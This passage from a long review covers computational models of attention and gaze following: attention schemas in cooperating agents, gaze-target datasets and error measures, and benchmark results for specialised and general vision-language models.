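New pixels are those that nobody had coloured before that turn, and overlapping pixels are those that both networks chose. If a team colours 100 new pixels with no overlap, it earns 0.5 × 100 = 50. If 5 pixels overlap, it earns 50 / (1 + 8.5) ≈ 5.3, about what it would earn for 11 new pixels with no overlap. Even one overlapping pixel cuts the reward to 18.5. A network that can't predict which pixels its partner will choose should therefore colour very little.

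Farrell and colleagues trained each type of team 15 times and averaged the results over the whole of training:

| Networks with a schema | Mean reward | Mean overlapping pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.04 | 54.51 |
| One | 1.91 | 54.89 |
| Neither | 1.76 | 57.79 |

Teams in which both networks had schemas earned about 16 per cent more than teams in which neither did. As training went on, the teams with schemas also coloured more pixels per turn and overlapped less, which is consistent with better coordination.

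In mixed teams, the network with a schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, but not the reverse. This would fit the first experiment, where the main benefit of a schema was to make a network easier to read.

But an uneven division of work reduces overlap even if neither network predicts anything. Suppose 1,000 pixels are still blank and both networks choose at random. If each chooses 50, they will overlap on an average of 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 pixels. If one chooses 10 and the other 90, the average is 10 × 90 / 1,000 = 0.9, although together they still choose 100. A network that switches off much of its attention might choose fewer pixels for that reason alone, and its partner could then choose more.

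The partners also trained together, so they could have developed habits specific to their pair, such as one starting at the top and the other at the bottom. Such a habit would let them coordinate well without either network modelling the other's attention. Pairing networks from different training runs would show how much of their success depended on these habits.

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, are more optimistic. They write that building attention schemas into networks has consistently improved performance in cooperative tasks, and cite four studies. Two of these, by Wilterson and Graziano and by the group that followed up their work, concern agents controlling their own attention. Only the other two bear on cooperation: Liu and colleagues' study, which found a marginal advantage, and the colouring task. Normandale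 and colleagues also propose examining the inner workings of small networks to find out whether the networks use their self-models to understand others, which existing experiments haven't established.

### Inferring a teammate's attention

Long, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, built agents that explicitly use what they have learned about their own attention to work out what a teammate is attending to. The agents move around a flat surface, where they may have to occupy landmarks, chase other agents or avoid them. Training has three stages:

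1. An agent learns to give each possible goal an attention weight and to act on those weights. The researchers save its weights along with what it observed and did.
2. A second network learns from these records to infer the weights from the observations and actions.
3. The agent applies this second network to its teammates, as if it were in their position, and uses the inferred weights to adjust its own.

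In one game, three agents earn points for occupying three landmarks, and do best if each takes a different one. Long and colleagues teamed agents with unfamiliar partners that had learned by other methods. Agents that inferred their teammates' attention averaged 404 points, compared with 284 for similar agents that did not. The inferred attention weights almost always correctly identified the goal that an agent weighted most heavily.

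This is much closer to Graziano's proposal than a receiver that learns from labelled recordings is, because the agent never sees its teammates' true attention weights. But near-perfect accuracy is only weak evidence that it interprets their behaviour. These agents calculate their attention weights from what they observe, and the inferring network receives the same observations, so it can work out what an agent of its own kind would attend to in that position.

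People may do something similar when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. This works as long as the other person would attend to the same things as they would. If Ruth is waiting for a call, Tom would be wrong to assume that she is as absorbed in the menu as he is. Testing the inferring network on agents with different priorities in identical situations would show whether it can use their actions to correct its first guess.

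The rise from 284 to 404 points could also be due to extra information. Agents that inferred attention received their teammates' past observations and actions, and the comparison agents did not. To isolate the benefit of inferring attention, researchers would have to give the same information to agents that don't infer it.

Long and colleagues also had five people play alongside the agents. The agents that inferred attention earned more than the comparison agents in four of five roles. Five people are too few to show much about cooperation with humans in general, and nobody measured what these five were attending to.

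### Rewarding agents for joint attention

Agents can also coordinate their attention without inferring anything about each other. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, gave each agent a map showing how its attention was spread over its surroundings. They then rewarded agents for having similar maps:

reward = reward from the task − β × difference between the maps

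The difference is zero when the maps are identical, and β sets how much similarity matters. Suppose one agent puts 90 per cent of its attention on a stag and 10 per cent on a tree, while another does the reverse. Their maps differ by about 0.53, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference.

Lee and colleagues expected the extra reward to help when agents have to act together. If two agents can catch a stag only by stepping on it at the same moment, they will rarely succeed by exploring at random. They are more likely to step on it together if both are attending to it. Agents with the extra reward learned faster and earned more in several coordination tasks, and beginners learned faster alongside experts.

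This is not joint attention as psychologists such as Tomasello define it. The researchers calculated the reward during training, and an agent could earn it without being aware that another agent was attending to the same thing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism is not directly equivalent to the human one.

The difference matters when an agent meets a new partner. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this with a game in which two agents must choose the same card out of five without communicating. They have seven steps to deliberate before choosing privately. Agents trained with Lee and colleagues' reward always succeeded with their training partner, but did no better than chance with a partner from another training run. Each pair had evidently settled on a habit, such as always choosing green,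 that didn't work with other partners.

Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, makes three changes. During training, each agent sees the cards in a different order and with different colours, so a habit such as choosing green no longer works. Each agent also receives a map of where its partner was attending one step earlier. Finally, training encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next, with more weight on those the partner will reach sooner.

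MATE agents chose the same card in 87 per cent of games with their training partners and 82 per cent with new ones. Over the seven steps, their attention gradually converged on one card. Removing any of the three changes reduced success with new partners to chance. The agents could therefore use a partner's attention as a signal, even when the partner was new.

The method also helped in a foraging game where two agents had to pick up apples together. With new partners, MATE agents scored 0.446, compared with 0.229 for agents trained in the ordinary way. In a cooking game where only one agent knew the recipe, the advantage was less certain. With new partners, MATE scored 132.2 and the best rival method 125.3, but the standard error of that difference is about 15 points. The agents could see only part of the kitchen, and their views often didn't overlap, which limited how much they could use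 each other's attention.

MATE is closer to what people do than Lee and colleagues' reward is, because each agent responds to its partner's attention during the game and learns to anticipate where it will go. But an agent could simply choose whatever its partner has highlighted on the map, without representing why the partner attends to it. The agent also doesn't have to work out where its partner is attending, which is the hardest part of the task for people, because the map already shows this.

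## Computer vision models trained to find gaze targets

The agents in the card game received a map of their partner's attention, but a machine that watches people has to work from images. A standard task in computer vision covers part of this problem. The system receives an image with a box around one person's head and has to output the point that person is looking at. On some datasets it also has to decide whether the target is inside the image. For a photograph of the café with a box around Ruth's head, the correct answer would be the position of her phone.

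Of the four things Tom could ask about Ruth, the task covers only what she is looking at.

### How people labelled the images

Recasens, Khosla and colleagues introduced GazeFollow, the first large dataset for finding gaze targets, in *Where are they looking?* (2015). They took photographs from existing collections and paid online workers to mark each person's eyes and the point where they thought the person was looking. To catch careless workers, they mixed in images with known answers. Ten workers labelled each person in the test set. Their answers were close together for some people, but split between two places or widely scattered for others.

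*Detecting Attended Visual Targets in Video* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the task to video. Its dataset, VideoAttentionTarget, consists of clips from interviews, sitcoms, reality shows and films. In every frame, four annotators either marked a gaze point or recorded that the target was outside the frame, a category that includes looking at the camera.

In *ChildPlay*, Tafasca, Gupta and Odobez (2023) noticed that annotators had often wrongly marked frames in those labels as "outside" while people were turning from one thing to another. For their own dataset of children playing, they added separate labels for gaze shifts, closed eyes, hidden faces and uncertain cases. They also required each gaze point to lie on the object itself, because a point just beside a toy may fall on a wall several metres behind it.

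| | GazeFollow | VideoAttentionTarget | ChildPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 122,143 photographs | Clips from 50 shows | 401 clips from 95 videos |
| Labelled cases | 130,339 | 164,541 | 257,928 |
| Labellers | Online workers | Team of four | Team of seven |
| Labels for each test case | About ten | One, plus extra labels to measure agreement | One, with 2,000 cases labelled twice |
| Targets that are heads | 23% | 69% | 16% for children, 44% for adults |

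### How researchers measure errors

Most systems output a heatmap, a grid laid over the image, often 64 by 64 cells. Each cell holds a score for how likely the person is to be looking there. During training, researchers compare the heatmap with a map with a small blob around the labelled point. In testing, they take the highest-scoring cell as the system's prediction.

The main measure is L2 error, the straight-line distance between the predicted point and the labelled one, with the image's width and height each scaled to 1:

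L2 error = √((*x* − *x*′)² + (*y* − *y*′)²)

Suppose the label is at (0.50, 0.40) and the prediction is at (0.56, 0.48). The error is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the prediction misses by 100 pixels, because it is 60 pixels too far across and 80 too far down. If the image shows two metres of the café from side to side, that is about 20 centimetres, which could be the distance from a phone to a cup. In a wide image, the same error covers more pixels horizontally than vertically.

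Because GazeFollow has ten labels for each test case, researchers report two distance errors. The average error is the distance from the prediction to the mean of the ten points, and the minimum error is the distance to the nearest one. The two can rank systems differently. Suppose six workers mark Ruth's phone at *x* = 0.5 and four mark her cup at *x* = 0.7, at the same height, so the mean is at 0.58. A system that picks the phone has an average error of 0.08 and a minimum error of 0. A system that picks the bare table at 0.58, which no worker marked, has an average error of 0 and a minimum error of 0.08.

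Angular error is the angle at the person's head between the line to the predicted gaze target and the line to the labelled one. If the label is 0.4 from the head, a sideways miss of 0.1 gives an error of about 14°. A miss of 0.1 along the line of gaze gives no angular error, even if it puts the target on the wrong object.

Many papers also report AUC, which measures how well the heatmap ranks target areas above the rest of the image. AUC can be misleading. On GazeFollow, Chong and colleagues' system nearly matched the human AUC (0.921 against 0.924), but its average L2 error was larger (0.137 against 0.096). Miao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmniGF* that AUC favours heatmaps with several peaks over ones that locate the target precisely.

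### Combining the head with the scene

The 2015 system had two branches. One received a close-up of the head and its position, and produced a map of where the person might be looking. The other received the whole image, with no indication of whose gaze to follow, and produced a map of things people tend to look at. The system multiplied the two maps cell by cell, so a location scored highly only if its value was high in both.

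This resembles the Bayesian calculation in which Tom multiplied how well each object fitted the angle of Ruth's head by how likely she was to look at it. The scene branch supplied something like the prior. Training led it to give more weight to screens, balls, pizzas and heads than to floors and horizons. But its map was the same for everyone in the image, so it could not give Ruth's coat extra weight on the grounds that she was about to leave.

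Recasens and colleagues measured each branch's contribution by removing its input. The full system had an average error of 0.190 and an angular error of 24°. These rose to 0.221 and 27° without the scene, and to 0.264 and 41° without the close-up of the head. The head evidently provided most of the information about direction, while the scene helped more with how far along the line of gaze the target was.

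A flat image can put things on the same line that are metres apart in the room. Ruth's gaze may appear to cross both her phone and a stranger at a table far behind her. Later systems added estimates of depth, and sometimes body posture, to deal with this. The one that Tafasca and colleagues built for ChildPlay has four steps:

1. It estimates how far away each part of the image is and builds a three-dimensional model of the scene.
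2. It predicts the direction of gaze in three dimensions from a close-up of the head.
3. It scores every point in the scene by how close it lies to that direction. Points within about 26° score at least 0.9, and a point 60° away scores only 0.12.
4. It combines these scores with the image to find the target.

Tafasca and colleagues compared a model that used depth with a version that used a flat cone of gaze. On ChildPlay, which neither had been trained on, the error was 0.115 with depth and 0.127 without. Depth did not help on GazeFollow (0.125 with, 0.122 without), perhaps because its scenes are simpler and the labelled people are usually in the foreground.

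### One large encoder

Each extra input needs its own model, which makes a system harder to train and adds another source of mistakes. *Gaze-LLE* (Ryan, Bati and colleagues, 2024) removed nearly all of these parts. It uses DINOv2, an image encoder that had already learned general visual features from a very large collection of images, without changing it. Gaze-LLE adds a learned marker to the encoder's output at the position of the person's head, and a small decoder turns the result into a heatmap. It needed only about 2.8 million trained parameters, compared with typically 25 to 105 million for earlier systems, and was more accurate.

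The decoder was essential. When Ryan and colleagues simply put DINOv2 into three older systems, all three got worse. With a suitable decoder, a separate branch for the head made almost no difference. In a simplified version of the system, the average error was 0.113 with the branch and 0.114 without it. Without the marker, Gaze-LLE could still find the target in an image of one person. In images of several people, it found a plausible target for somebody, but not always for the right person.

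DINOv2's features must therefore contain a good deal of information about which way heads are pointing, although nobody trained it to follow gaze. Gaze direction thus seems to be an ordinary visual property that a general system can pick up, much as Langton and colleagues suggested that ordinary cells in the visual cortex could estimate it. This doesn't suggest that the encoder attributes seeing to anyone.

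Most earlier systems handled one person at a time. *A Novel Framework for Multi-Person Temporal Gaze Following and Social Gaze Prediction* (Gupta, Tafasca and colleagues, 2024) introduced MTGS, which handles everyone in a scene together. It keeps a separate description of each person and lets these descriptions exchange information with the scene, with each other and across video frames. It predicts gaze targets, whether one person is looking at another, and whether two people are looking at each other or at the same thing. Learning to predict gaze targets and these relationships together improved its predictions of both. This makes sense because if Tom is looking at Ruth's face and she seems to be looking back, each estimate supports the other.

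### Gaze following inside a vision-language model

The newest systems build on vision-language models (VLMs), general AI models that take images and text and answer in text. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts a fairly small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, so that it can return a point, a box, a heatmap or a description of what someone is looking at. Tang and colleagues have also run it on a humanoid robot.

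LookAnything includes three groups of learned queries, which are extra inputs that gather information as the model processes an image. During training, one group must produce a depth map, another a mask of the person's head, and the third a heatmap of the gaze target. The groups cannot exchange information directly, but the part of the model that generates the answer can use all three. This training teaches the model about depth and heads, so it doesn't need separate models to supply depth maps or close-ups of heads when it is in use.

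Tang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system to see what mattered. Removing all three groups of queries did the most damage. Without the heatmap queries, LookAnything became much worse at locating targets. Losing the head queries mainly hurt its answers to multiple-choice questions, and losing the depth queries hurt its open-ended answers. Other changes had these effects on its average error across five datasets:

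| Version | Average L2 error |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.109 |
| Later groups of queries can use earlier ones | 0.111 |
| One shared group of queries for all three maps | 0.112 |
| Vision encoder left unchanged | 0.138 |

Keeping the queries separate helped only slightly, while adapting the vision encoder helped far more. This seems to conflict with Gaze-LLE's success with a frozen encoder, but the two systems use different encoders. When Ryan and colleagues tried four encoders in Gaze-LLE, the average error on GazeFollow ranged widely, from 0.099 to 0.151.

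The ablations show that maps of depth, heads and likely targets help LookAnything answer questions about gaze. The maps describe the layout of a scene but don't represent whether a person chose to look at something, how absorbed she is or what might distract her. The ablations therefore provide no evidence of a model of attention in Graziano's sense.

LookAnything was also trained on about 303,000 questions and answers drawn from seven datasets, whereas the specialist models were trained on GazeFollow and then separately on each of the other datasets. Some of its advantage may come from this broader training. However, it generalised well to images from operating rooms, which were unlike anything in its training data. Its error on them was 0.076, compared with 0.084 for Gaze-LLE.

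OmniGF, which Miao and colleagues built on a different version of Qwen3-VL, shows that text alone is a poor way to give a location. After further training, the model had an average error of 0.114 on GazeFollow when it wrote its answer as coordinates. Adding a branch that produces a heatmap reduced this to 0.104, and adding close-ups of people's heads reduced it further to 0.091. By contrast, a head branch had added almost nothing to Ryan and colleagues' design. The close-ups may have helped OmniGF because a face can occupy only a few dozen pixels in a full scene, and Qwen3-VL's encoder may preserve less of that detail than DINOv2.

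### Comparing the models with people

The best systems now match or beat a single human on GazeFollow but not on VideoAttentionTarget. The figures below for Gaze-LLE on GazeFollow and for MTGS come from Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), who re-tested both in *Eyes on VLM*. They used a later version of MTGS that includes DINOv2 and works on single frames.

| | GazeFollow, average error | GazeFollow, minimum error | VideoAttentionTarget error |
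|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 0.096 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Chong and colleagues' system | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| Tafasca and colleagues' system | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| MTGS | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| OmniGF | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.096 |
| LookAnything | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.098 |

The recent systems have nearly the same error on both datasets, while the human score changes from 0.096 to 0.051. The different conclusions about how the systems compare with people are therefore due more to the labels than to the systems.

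On GazeFollow, the human score is the distance from one worker's label to the mean of the other nine. If the labels for an image scatter independently around some centre, with a typical distance of *σ*, one label will typically be *σ*√(1 + 1/9) ≈ 1.05*σ* from the mean of nine others. A system that always predicted the centre would be only *σ*/√10 ≈ 0.32*σ* from the mean of all ten, so its error would be about 30 per cent of the human's, or 0.029. A system can therefore beat the human score by being closer to the average label than one worker typically is, and still be far from perfect.

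On VideoAttentionTarget, the human score compares individual annotators with each other. Two labels will typically be √2 times as far from each other as each is from the centre of all the labels, so a system that always predicted the centre would have an error of about 0.051/√2 = 0.036. By this rough calculation, the best systems have about three times the lowest achievable error on both datasets, and the apparent contradiction largely disappears. The exact figures depend on how the labels scatter, particularly when annotators are divided between two objects.

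The same calculation implies that labels on GazeFollow scatter about two and a half times as widely as those on VideoAttentionTarget. Small teams labelling clips probably produce more consistent labels than online workers looking at single photographs, often at low resolution. Another possible reason is that 69 per cent of VideoAttentionTarget's targets are heads, which are compact and easy to agree on, but annotators agreed just as closely on ChildPlay, where far fewer targets are heads and the human error is 0.048. ChildPlay's annotators could also mark a case as uncertain instead of guessing. OmniGF's error on ChildPlay is 0.090, again nearly twice the human error.

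LookAnything's scores on GazeFollow also show the difference between the two measures. It ties for the best average error but has a worse minimum error than the other recent systems. A system that sometimes answered with a point between two likely targets would show this pattern, though we can't tell from these scores whether LookAnything does so. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues asked VLMs for several answers to the same question, the answers tended to cluster around different possible targets, and averaging them consistently improved the score.

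L2 error can also fail to show how often a system picks the wrong object. A system that misses by 0.03 in 80 per cent of cases and by 0.36 in the rest has an average error of 0.096, as does one that always misses by 0.096. The first would be more useful to a robot that has to fetch what someone is looking at. GazeHOI, a dataset of people using objects, addresses this with a measure of how often the predicted point falls inside a box around the correct object. Gaze-LLE scored 71 per cent, LookAnything 77 per cent and OmniGF 79 per cent.

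Distance error can be misleading, as results for children show. Before training on ChildPlay, Tafasca and colleagues' system had a slightly lower L2 error for children than for adults (0.112 against 0.119). But when it placed a child's gaze on someone's head, it matched the label only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for adults. Children mostly look at toys near them, so even a wrong prediction is often close to the right point.

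### What the labels measure

The labels in all three datasets record what an annotator thought someone was looking at. Nobody tracked the eyes of the people in the images or asked them what they had noticed. A system with zero error would reproduce the annotators' guesses, including their mistakes.

In that sense, these systems model the observer more than the actor. People tended to favour faces when Dawson and colleagues asked them whether a gaze cursor had hit its target. If annotators do the same, a system trained on their labels will probably learn that preference, which will then count as accuracy in the tests.

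The labels in GOO-Real, a set of images taken in a shop, are more independent because researchers told the participants which objects to look at. Without training on these images, Gaze-LLE had an error of about 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 on VideoAttentionTarget and ChildPlay. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because people in the shop rarely face the camera, and because the labels reflect what participants had been told to look at, which an observer can't always infer from an image. Human observers' scores on the same images would help to separate these two reasons. If the observers also did badly, the images may contain too little information.

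Even perfect labels of this kind would record only where people look. For the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it, the correct label would still be the gorilla. Because no label shows whether a person has noticed what is in front of them, a system can't improve its training score by working this out.

These systems arguably learn something about attention, since they learn what people usually look at, for example that a lit screen attracts more looks than a floor. Any good model of attention would include this knowledge, but only as a small part, and a system can use it without representing attention as a process that shifts, lingers and affects what people do.

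### What video adds

Video should make gaze targets easier to find. Han and Eckstein's observers used a turning head's movement as well as its final position when they followed it. Gupta and colleagues note that coordinated head and eye movements can reveal gaze direction when the eyes are hard to see. So far, though, the benefit has been small. Chong and colleagues reduced their error on VideoAttentionTarget from 0.147 to 0.134 by letting their system carry information from one frame to the next. Wang and colleagues report that other attempts have brought little or no improvement, so most systems still process each frame separately.

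One reason may be that people look at most things for a while. During that time, the previous frame contains almost the same information as the current one. Movement matters most when gaze shifts, but shifts take up few frames, so they have little effect on an average score.

Video is more useful for recognising events. Chong and colleagues used their heatmaps to detect when toddlers looked from a toy to an adult's eyes within 0.7 seconds, a pattern clinicians use when assessing joint attention. Their recordings of 20 toddlers contained 623 such shifts. A classifier given only the video frames found 57 per cent of them, and 54 per cent of its detections were correct. Adding the heatmaps raised these figures to 76 and 71 per cent. Clinical experts scored 92 and 90 per cent.

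They also detected when people were looking at the same thing by adding everyone's heatmaps. Each map can reach a maximum of 1, so a total near 2 means two people's predicted targets coincide. With a threshold of 1.8, the system correctly judged whether people were sharing a target 83 per cent of the time. This is joint attention only in the looser sense, because adding heatmaps cannot show whether either person is aware of the other.

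These systems locate the target in frames they have already received, and none of them forecasts where a person will look next. The system in *Following Gaze in Video* (Recasens, Vondrick and colleagues, 2017) comes closer in one respect, because it can find a target that appears only in a different frame, for example after the camera has moved. But the person is already looking at that target, so the system does not have to predict a shift of attention.

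Other systems do forecast gaze, but from first-person video, where the camera moves with the person whose gaze is being predicted. *Towards Social AI* (2024), a survey of how machines interpret social behaviour, describes work on anticipating gaze in future frames of such video. Tom would need to forecast Ruth's gaze while watching her from across the table.

Researchers could test this on existing video datasets, but they would have to choose the frames carefully. If a look lasts two seconds in a video with 30 frames a second, a system that always predicts "no change" for the next frame will be right 59 times out of 60. A fair test would score only the moments when gaze moves to something new, and compare the system with simple rules such as choosing the nearest face. ChildPlay's separate label for gaze shifts would help find these moments. Tafasca and colleagues found that the labels in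 VideoAttentionTarget are least reliable during gaze shifts.

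## Tests of general vision-language models

Gaze-LLE's encoder had learned a good deal about head direction before anyone trained it to follow gaze. General vision-language models (VLMs) might learn more, because they train on large collections of images and text, and captions often mention what people are reading, watching or reaching for. *VL4Gaze* (2025), which introduced 489,000 image-text pairs about gaze, treats it as an open question whether this training is enough for a model to follow gaze. If it is, a VLM should be able to tell that Ruth is looking at her phone without having seen a labelled gaze point. Researchers test this zero-shot, meaning they give a model the task without training it on examples first.

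### Models from 2025 and earlier

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, took 900 photographs of an actor looking at one of two to four objects on a table. They varied the actor, the objects, the distance between the objects and the camera's position. The question was multiple choice and named the objects, so a model did not have to give coordinates. They tested 111 VLMs on every photograph and 65 people on 45 photographs each.

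People were right 91 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 42 per cent, and 94 of the 111 models did not reliably beat that. Five of the best, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got about half the answers right. That is worse than it sounds. Suppose a model can tell the answer in a fraction *k* of the photographs and guesses in the rest:

accuracy = *k* + 0.42 × (1 − *k*)

An accuracy of 50 per cent then gives a *k* of about 0.14, compared with 0.84 for people. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its accuracy. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show how well later ones do.

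The five strong models were evidently extracting a rough direction from the image, not only guessing. Relative to chance, accuracy fell for all five when there were more objects, and for four when the objects were closer together. A model that ignored the photograph would show neither pattern. The five models' accuracy hardly depended on which objects were on the table or how the researchers worded the question.

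Zhang and colleagues suspect that this direction came from the head and not the eyes. People did worse when they saw the actor from the side, where the angle of the eyes is harder to judge. The models showed no clear drop, as one would expect if they weren't using the eyes. The evidence is indirect, though, and for most of the models the study was too small to rule out an effect of the camera's position. A more direct test would use photographs of actors facing one object while looking at another. A model that relied on the head would choose the object the actor was facing.

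### Locating a gaze target

EyeVLM, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, sets general models the harder task of writing the coordinates of a gaze target. These results are for the first 1,000 test cases in GazeFollow:

| | Angular error | Average L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| MTGS, a specialised model | 11.0° | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 14.2° | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.131 |
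| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 22.4° | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.3° | 0.175 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.1° | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not fine-tuned | 29.9° | 0.211 |

If Ruth's phone is 80 centimetres from her head, a sideways error of 11.0° puts the estimate about 16 centimetres from the phone. An error of 16.4° puts it about 24 centimetres away, and an error of 22.4° about 33 centimetres. Gemini would often find the right part of the table but would not reliably find the right object.

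Fine-tuning moved a model with 8 billion parameters from last place in this table to second. Training on just 1,000 examples reduced its angular error on the full test set to 25.4°, and using all of GazeFollow's training data reduced it to 14.5°. Wang and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged and trained only other parts of the model, so the encoder must already have been supplying much of the necessary information, which the rest of the model was not using well. Broad training seems to provide most of the visual information needed for gaze following without teaching a model to combine it into an accurate location.

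Better instructions can recover some of this unused ability. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B four versions of the task, without any fine-tuning:

| Instructions | Angular error |
|---|---|
| Task only | 48.5° |
| Suggestion to reason step by step | 36.2° |
| List of steps, such as judging head direction and listing possible targets | 33.5° |
| Two worked examples with reasoning | 30.7° |

They conclude that locating a gaze target requires combining several cues, and that guided reasoning helps a model do this. But the guidance may also have encouraged the model to rely on what people usually look at. In one worked example, a large white cup is favoured partly because it is conspicuous and central to what another person is doing. Using such expectations is sensible Bayesian reasoning, but it could reduce the average error without making the model better at reading gaze. Testing the same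 instructions on people looking at dull objects would show how much of the gain depends on these expectations.

The models might also have struggled to write coordinates. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the image into a grid and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name the cell containing the target. With 16 cells it was right 12 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, but with 100 cells it did no better than chance. At every grid size, its distance error was larger than when it gave coordinates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring direction and spatial relationships from the image. However, naming a cell is an unusual task and may have added its own difficulties.

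### Eye contact and shared attention

EyeVLM also tests models with yes-or-no questions about pairs of people: whether one is looking at the other, whether they are looking at each other, and whether they are looking at the same thing. On these questions, the general models seem to come much closer to the specialised one. The F1 scores below combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

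| | Eye contact | Shared attention |
|---|---|---|
| MTGS | 0.902 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.932 | 0.723 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 0.879 | 0.717 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.850 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.628 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The last row is calculated rather than taken from the benchmark. Half the cases in the test are true, so a model that always answered "yes" would find every true case and be correct half the time, giving an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. ChatGPT's improvement over that baseline is about 90 per cent of MTGS's on eye contact, but only a third of MTGS's on shared attention.

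Guided reasoning did not help with these questions. With worked examples, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 0.794 to 0.756 for eye contact and from 0.630 to 0.538 for shared attention, on a larger set of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that judging social gaze depends less on precise geometry than on understanding the situation, which language training may already provide. A model that has learned how conversations work can predict that two people talking across a table are looking at each other. The researchers say this explanation needs further testing.

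A model that relied on such knowledge might hardly need the image, so Wang and colleagues removed it. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B only the question and the positions of the two heads, and also tested Qwen3-8B, a language model not trained on images. They measured average precision, which shows how well a model's confidence separates true cases from false ones and is about 0.5 at chance.

| | With the image | Without the image | Language model |
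|---|---|---|---|
| One person looking at the other | 0.661 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Eye contact | 0.731 | 0.533 | 0.493 |
| Shared attention | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.537 |

The model clearly used the image to judge eye contact, but on shared attention it did no better than a language model given no image. This undermines the authors' explanation that reasoning failed to help with shared attention because the model was already good at the task. Judging shared attention means following two gazes to the same place, so an error in following either one can make the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test with Gemini or ChatGPT, which may use the image better.

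The test without images also shows that F1 can be misleading. The model answered "yes" to more than 90 per cent of the questions about eye contact and still scored 0.690.

### Nine kinds of gaze question

Tang and colleagues, who built LookAnything, tested 33 general and robotics models on HoliGaze-Bench in November 2026. Its nine tasks include locating and describing gaze targets, finding who is looking at something, and recognising when a question has no clear answer. LookAnything, which has about 2 billion parameters, beat all 33 on average:

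| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | LookAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact with the camera | 84.0% | 82.4% | 84.7% |
| Direction of gaze, from four options | 78.5% | 57.3% | 86.3% |
| Gaze target, from several options | 60.9% | 51.0% | 76.4% |
| Average for all multiple-choice questions | 77.0% | 64.1% | 85.2% |
| Error when giving a point | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.094 |
| Overlap when drawing a box | 0.038 | 0.116 | 0.333 |

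The overlap is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

Tang and colleagues see locating things as the main weakness of general models. The results for points support this, but the results for boxes are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest point error of the 33 models, yet its boxes hardly overlapped the correct ones. It scored only 0.047 when asked to draw boxes round the heads of people looking at something, but it did well when it could choose the boxes from a list. Trouble producing boxes in the required form could explain this pattern better than trouble with gaze.

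LookAnything also had an advantage because Tang and colleagues had generated its training questions in the same way as the test questions, and largely from the same datasets. Its lead shows what special training can achieve, but would probably be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

General models were particularly poor at noticing ambiguity. When a description matched more than one person or object, the correct response was to decline to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 5 per cent of these cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 62 per cent. Even an assistant that follows gaze well should ask when it can't tell which of two women in red a question refers to.

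Scores also depend heavily on how researchers set the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's point error was 0.131 in EyeVLM but 0.194 in HoliGaze-Bench. EyeVLM gave the model the head position and two worked examples, while HoliGaze-Bench described the person in words and used a different mix of images. Miao and colleagues asked six general models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, to locate the gaze target of everyone in an image at once. The best model had an average error of 0.231.

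None of these gaze-following tests includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. General models improved considerably between the 2025 study and these benchmarks, so the newest ones may well do better.

### What another person can see

Researchers have tested some newer models on visual perspective-taking, the ability to judge what someone else can see or how it looks from their position. These tests are more like the experiments with barriers and goggles than like gaze following.

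For *Beyond Recognition* (2025), Góral, Ziarko and colleagues photographed toy figures beside objects, varying the object's position and the direction the figure faced. When asked whether the figure could see the object, GPT-4o was right for 87.5 per cent of 144 images and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for 59.0 per cent. Their scores fell to 59.0 and 39.6 per cent when they had to give the object's position from the figure's point of view. Both nearly always located the object correctly in the picture but were much less reliable at identifying which way the figure faced. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, lost marks on 39 images because it answered that a toy can't see.

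Models also struggled to tell which way a person was looking in pilot tests for *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The images showed the person from above with a symbol on the floor, and the researchers added an arrow along the line of sight to make the direction clearer. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged almost perfectly whether the person could see the symbol when the person faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, but it was right only 81 to 83 per cent of the time at angles in between.

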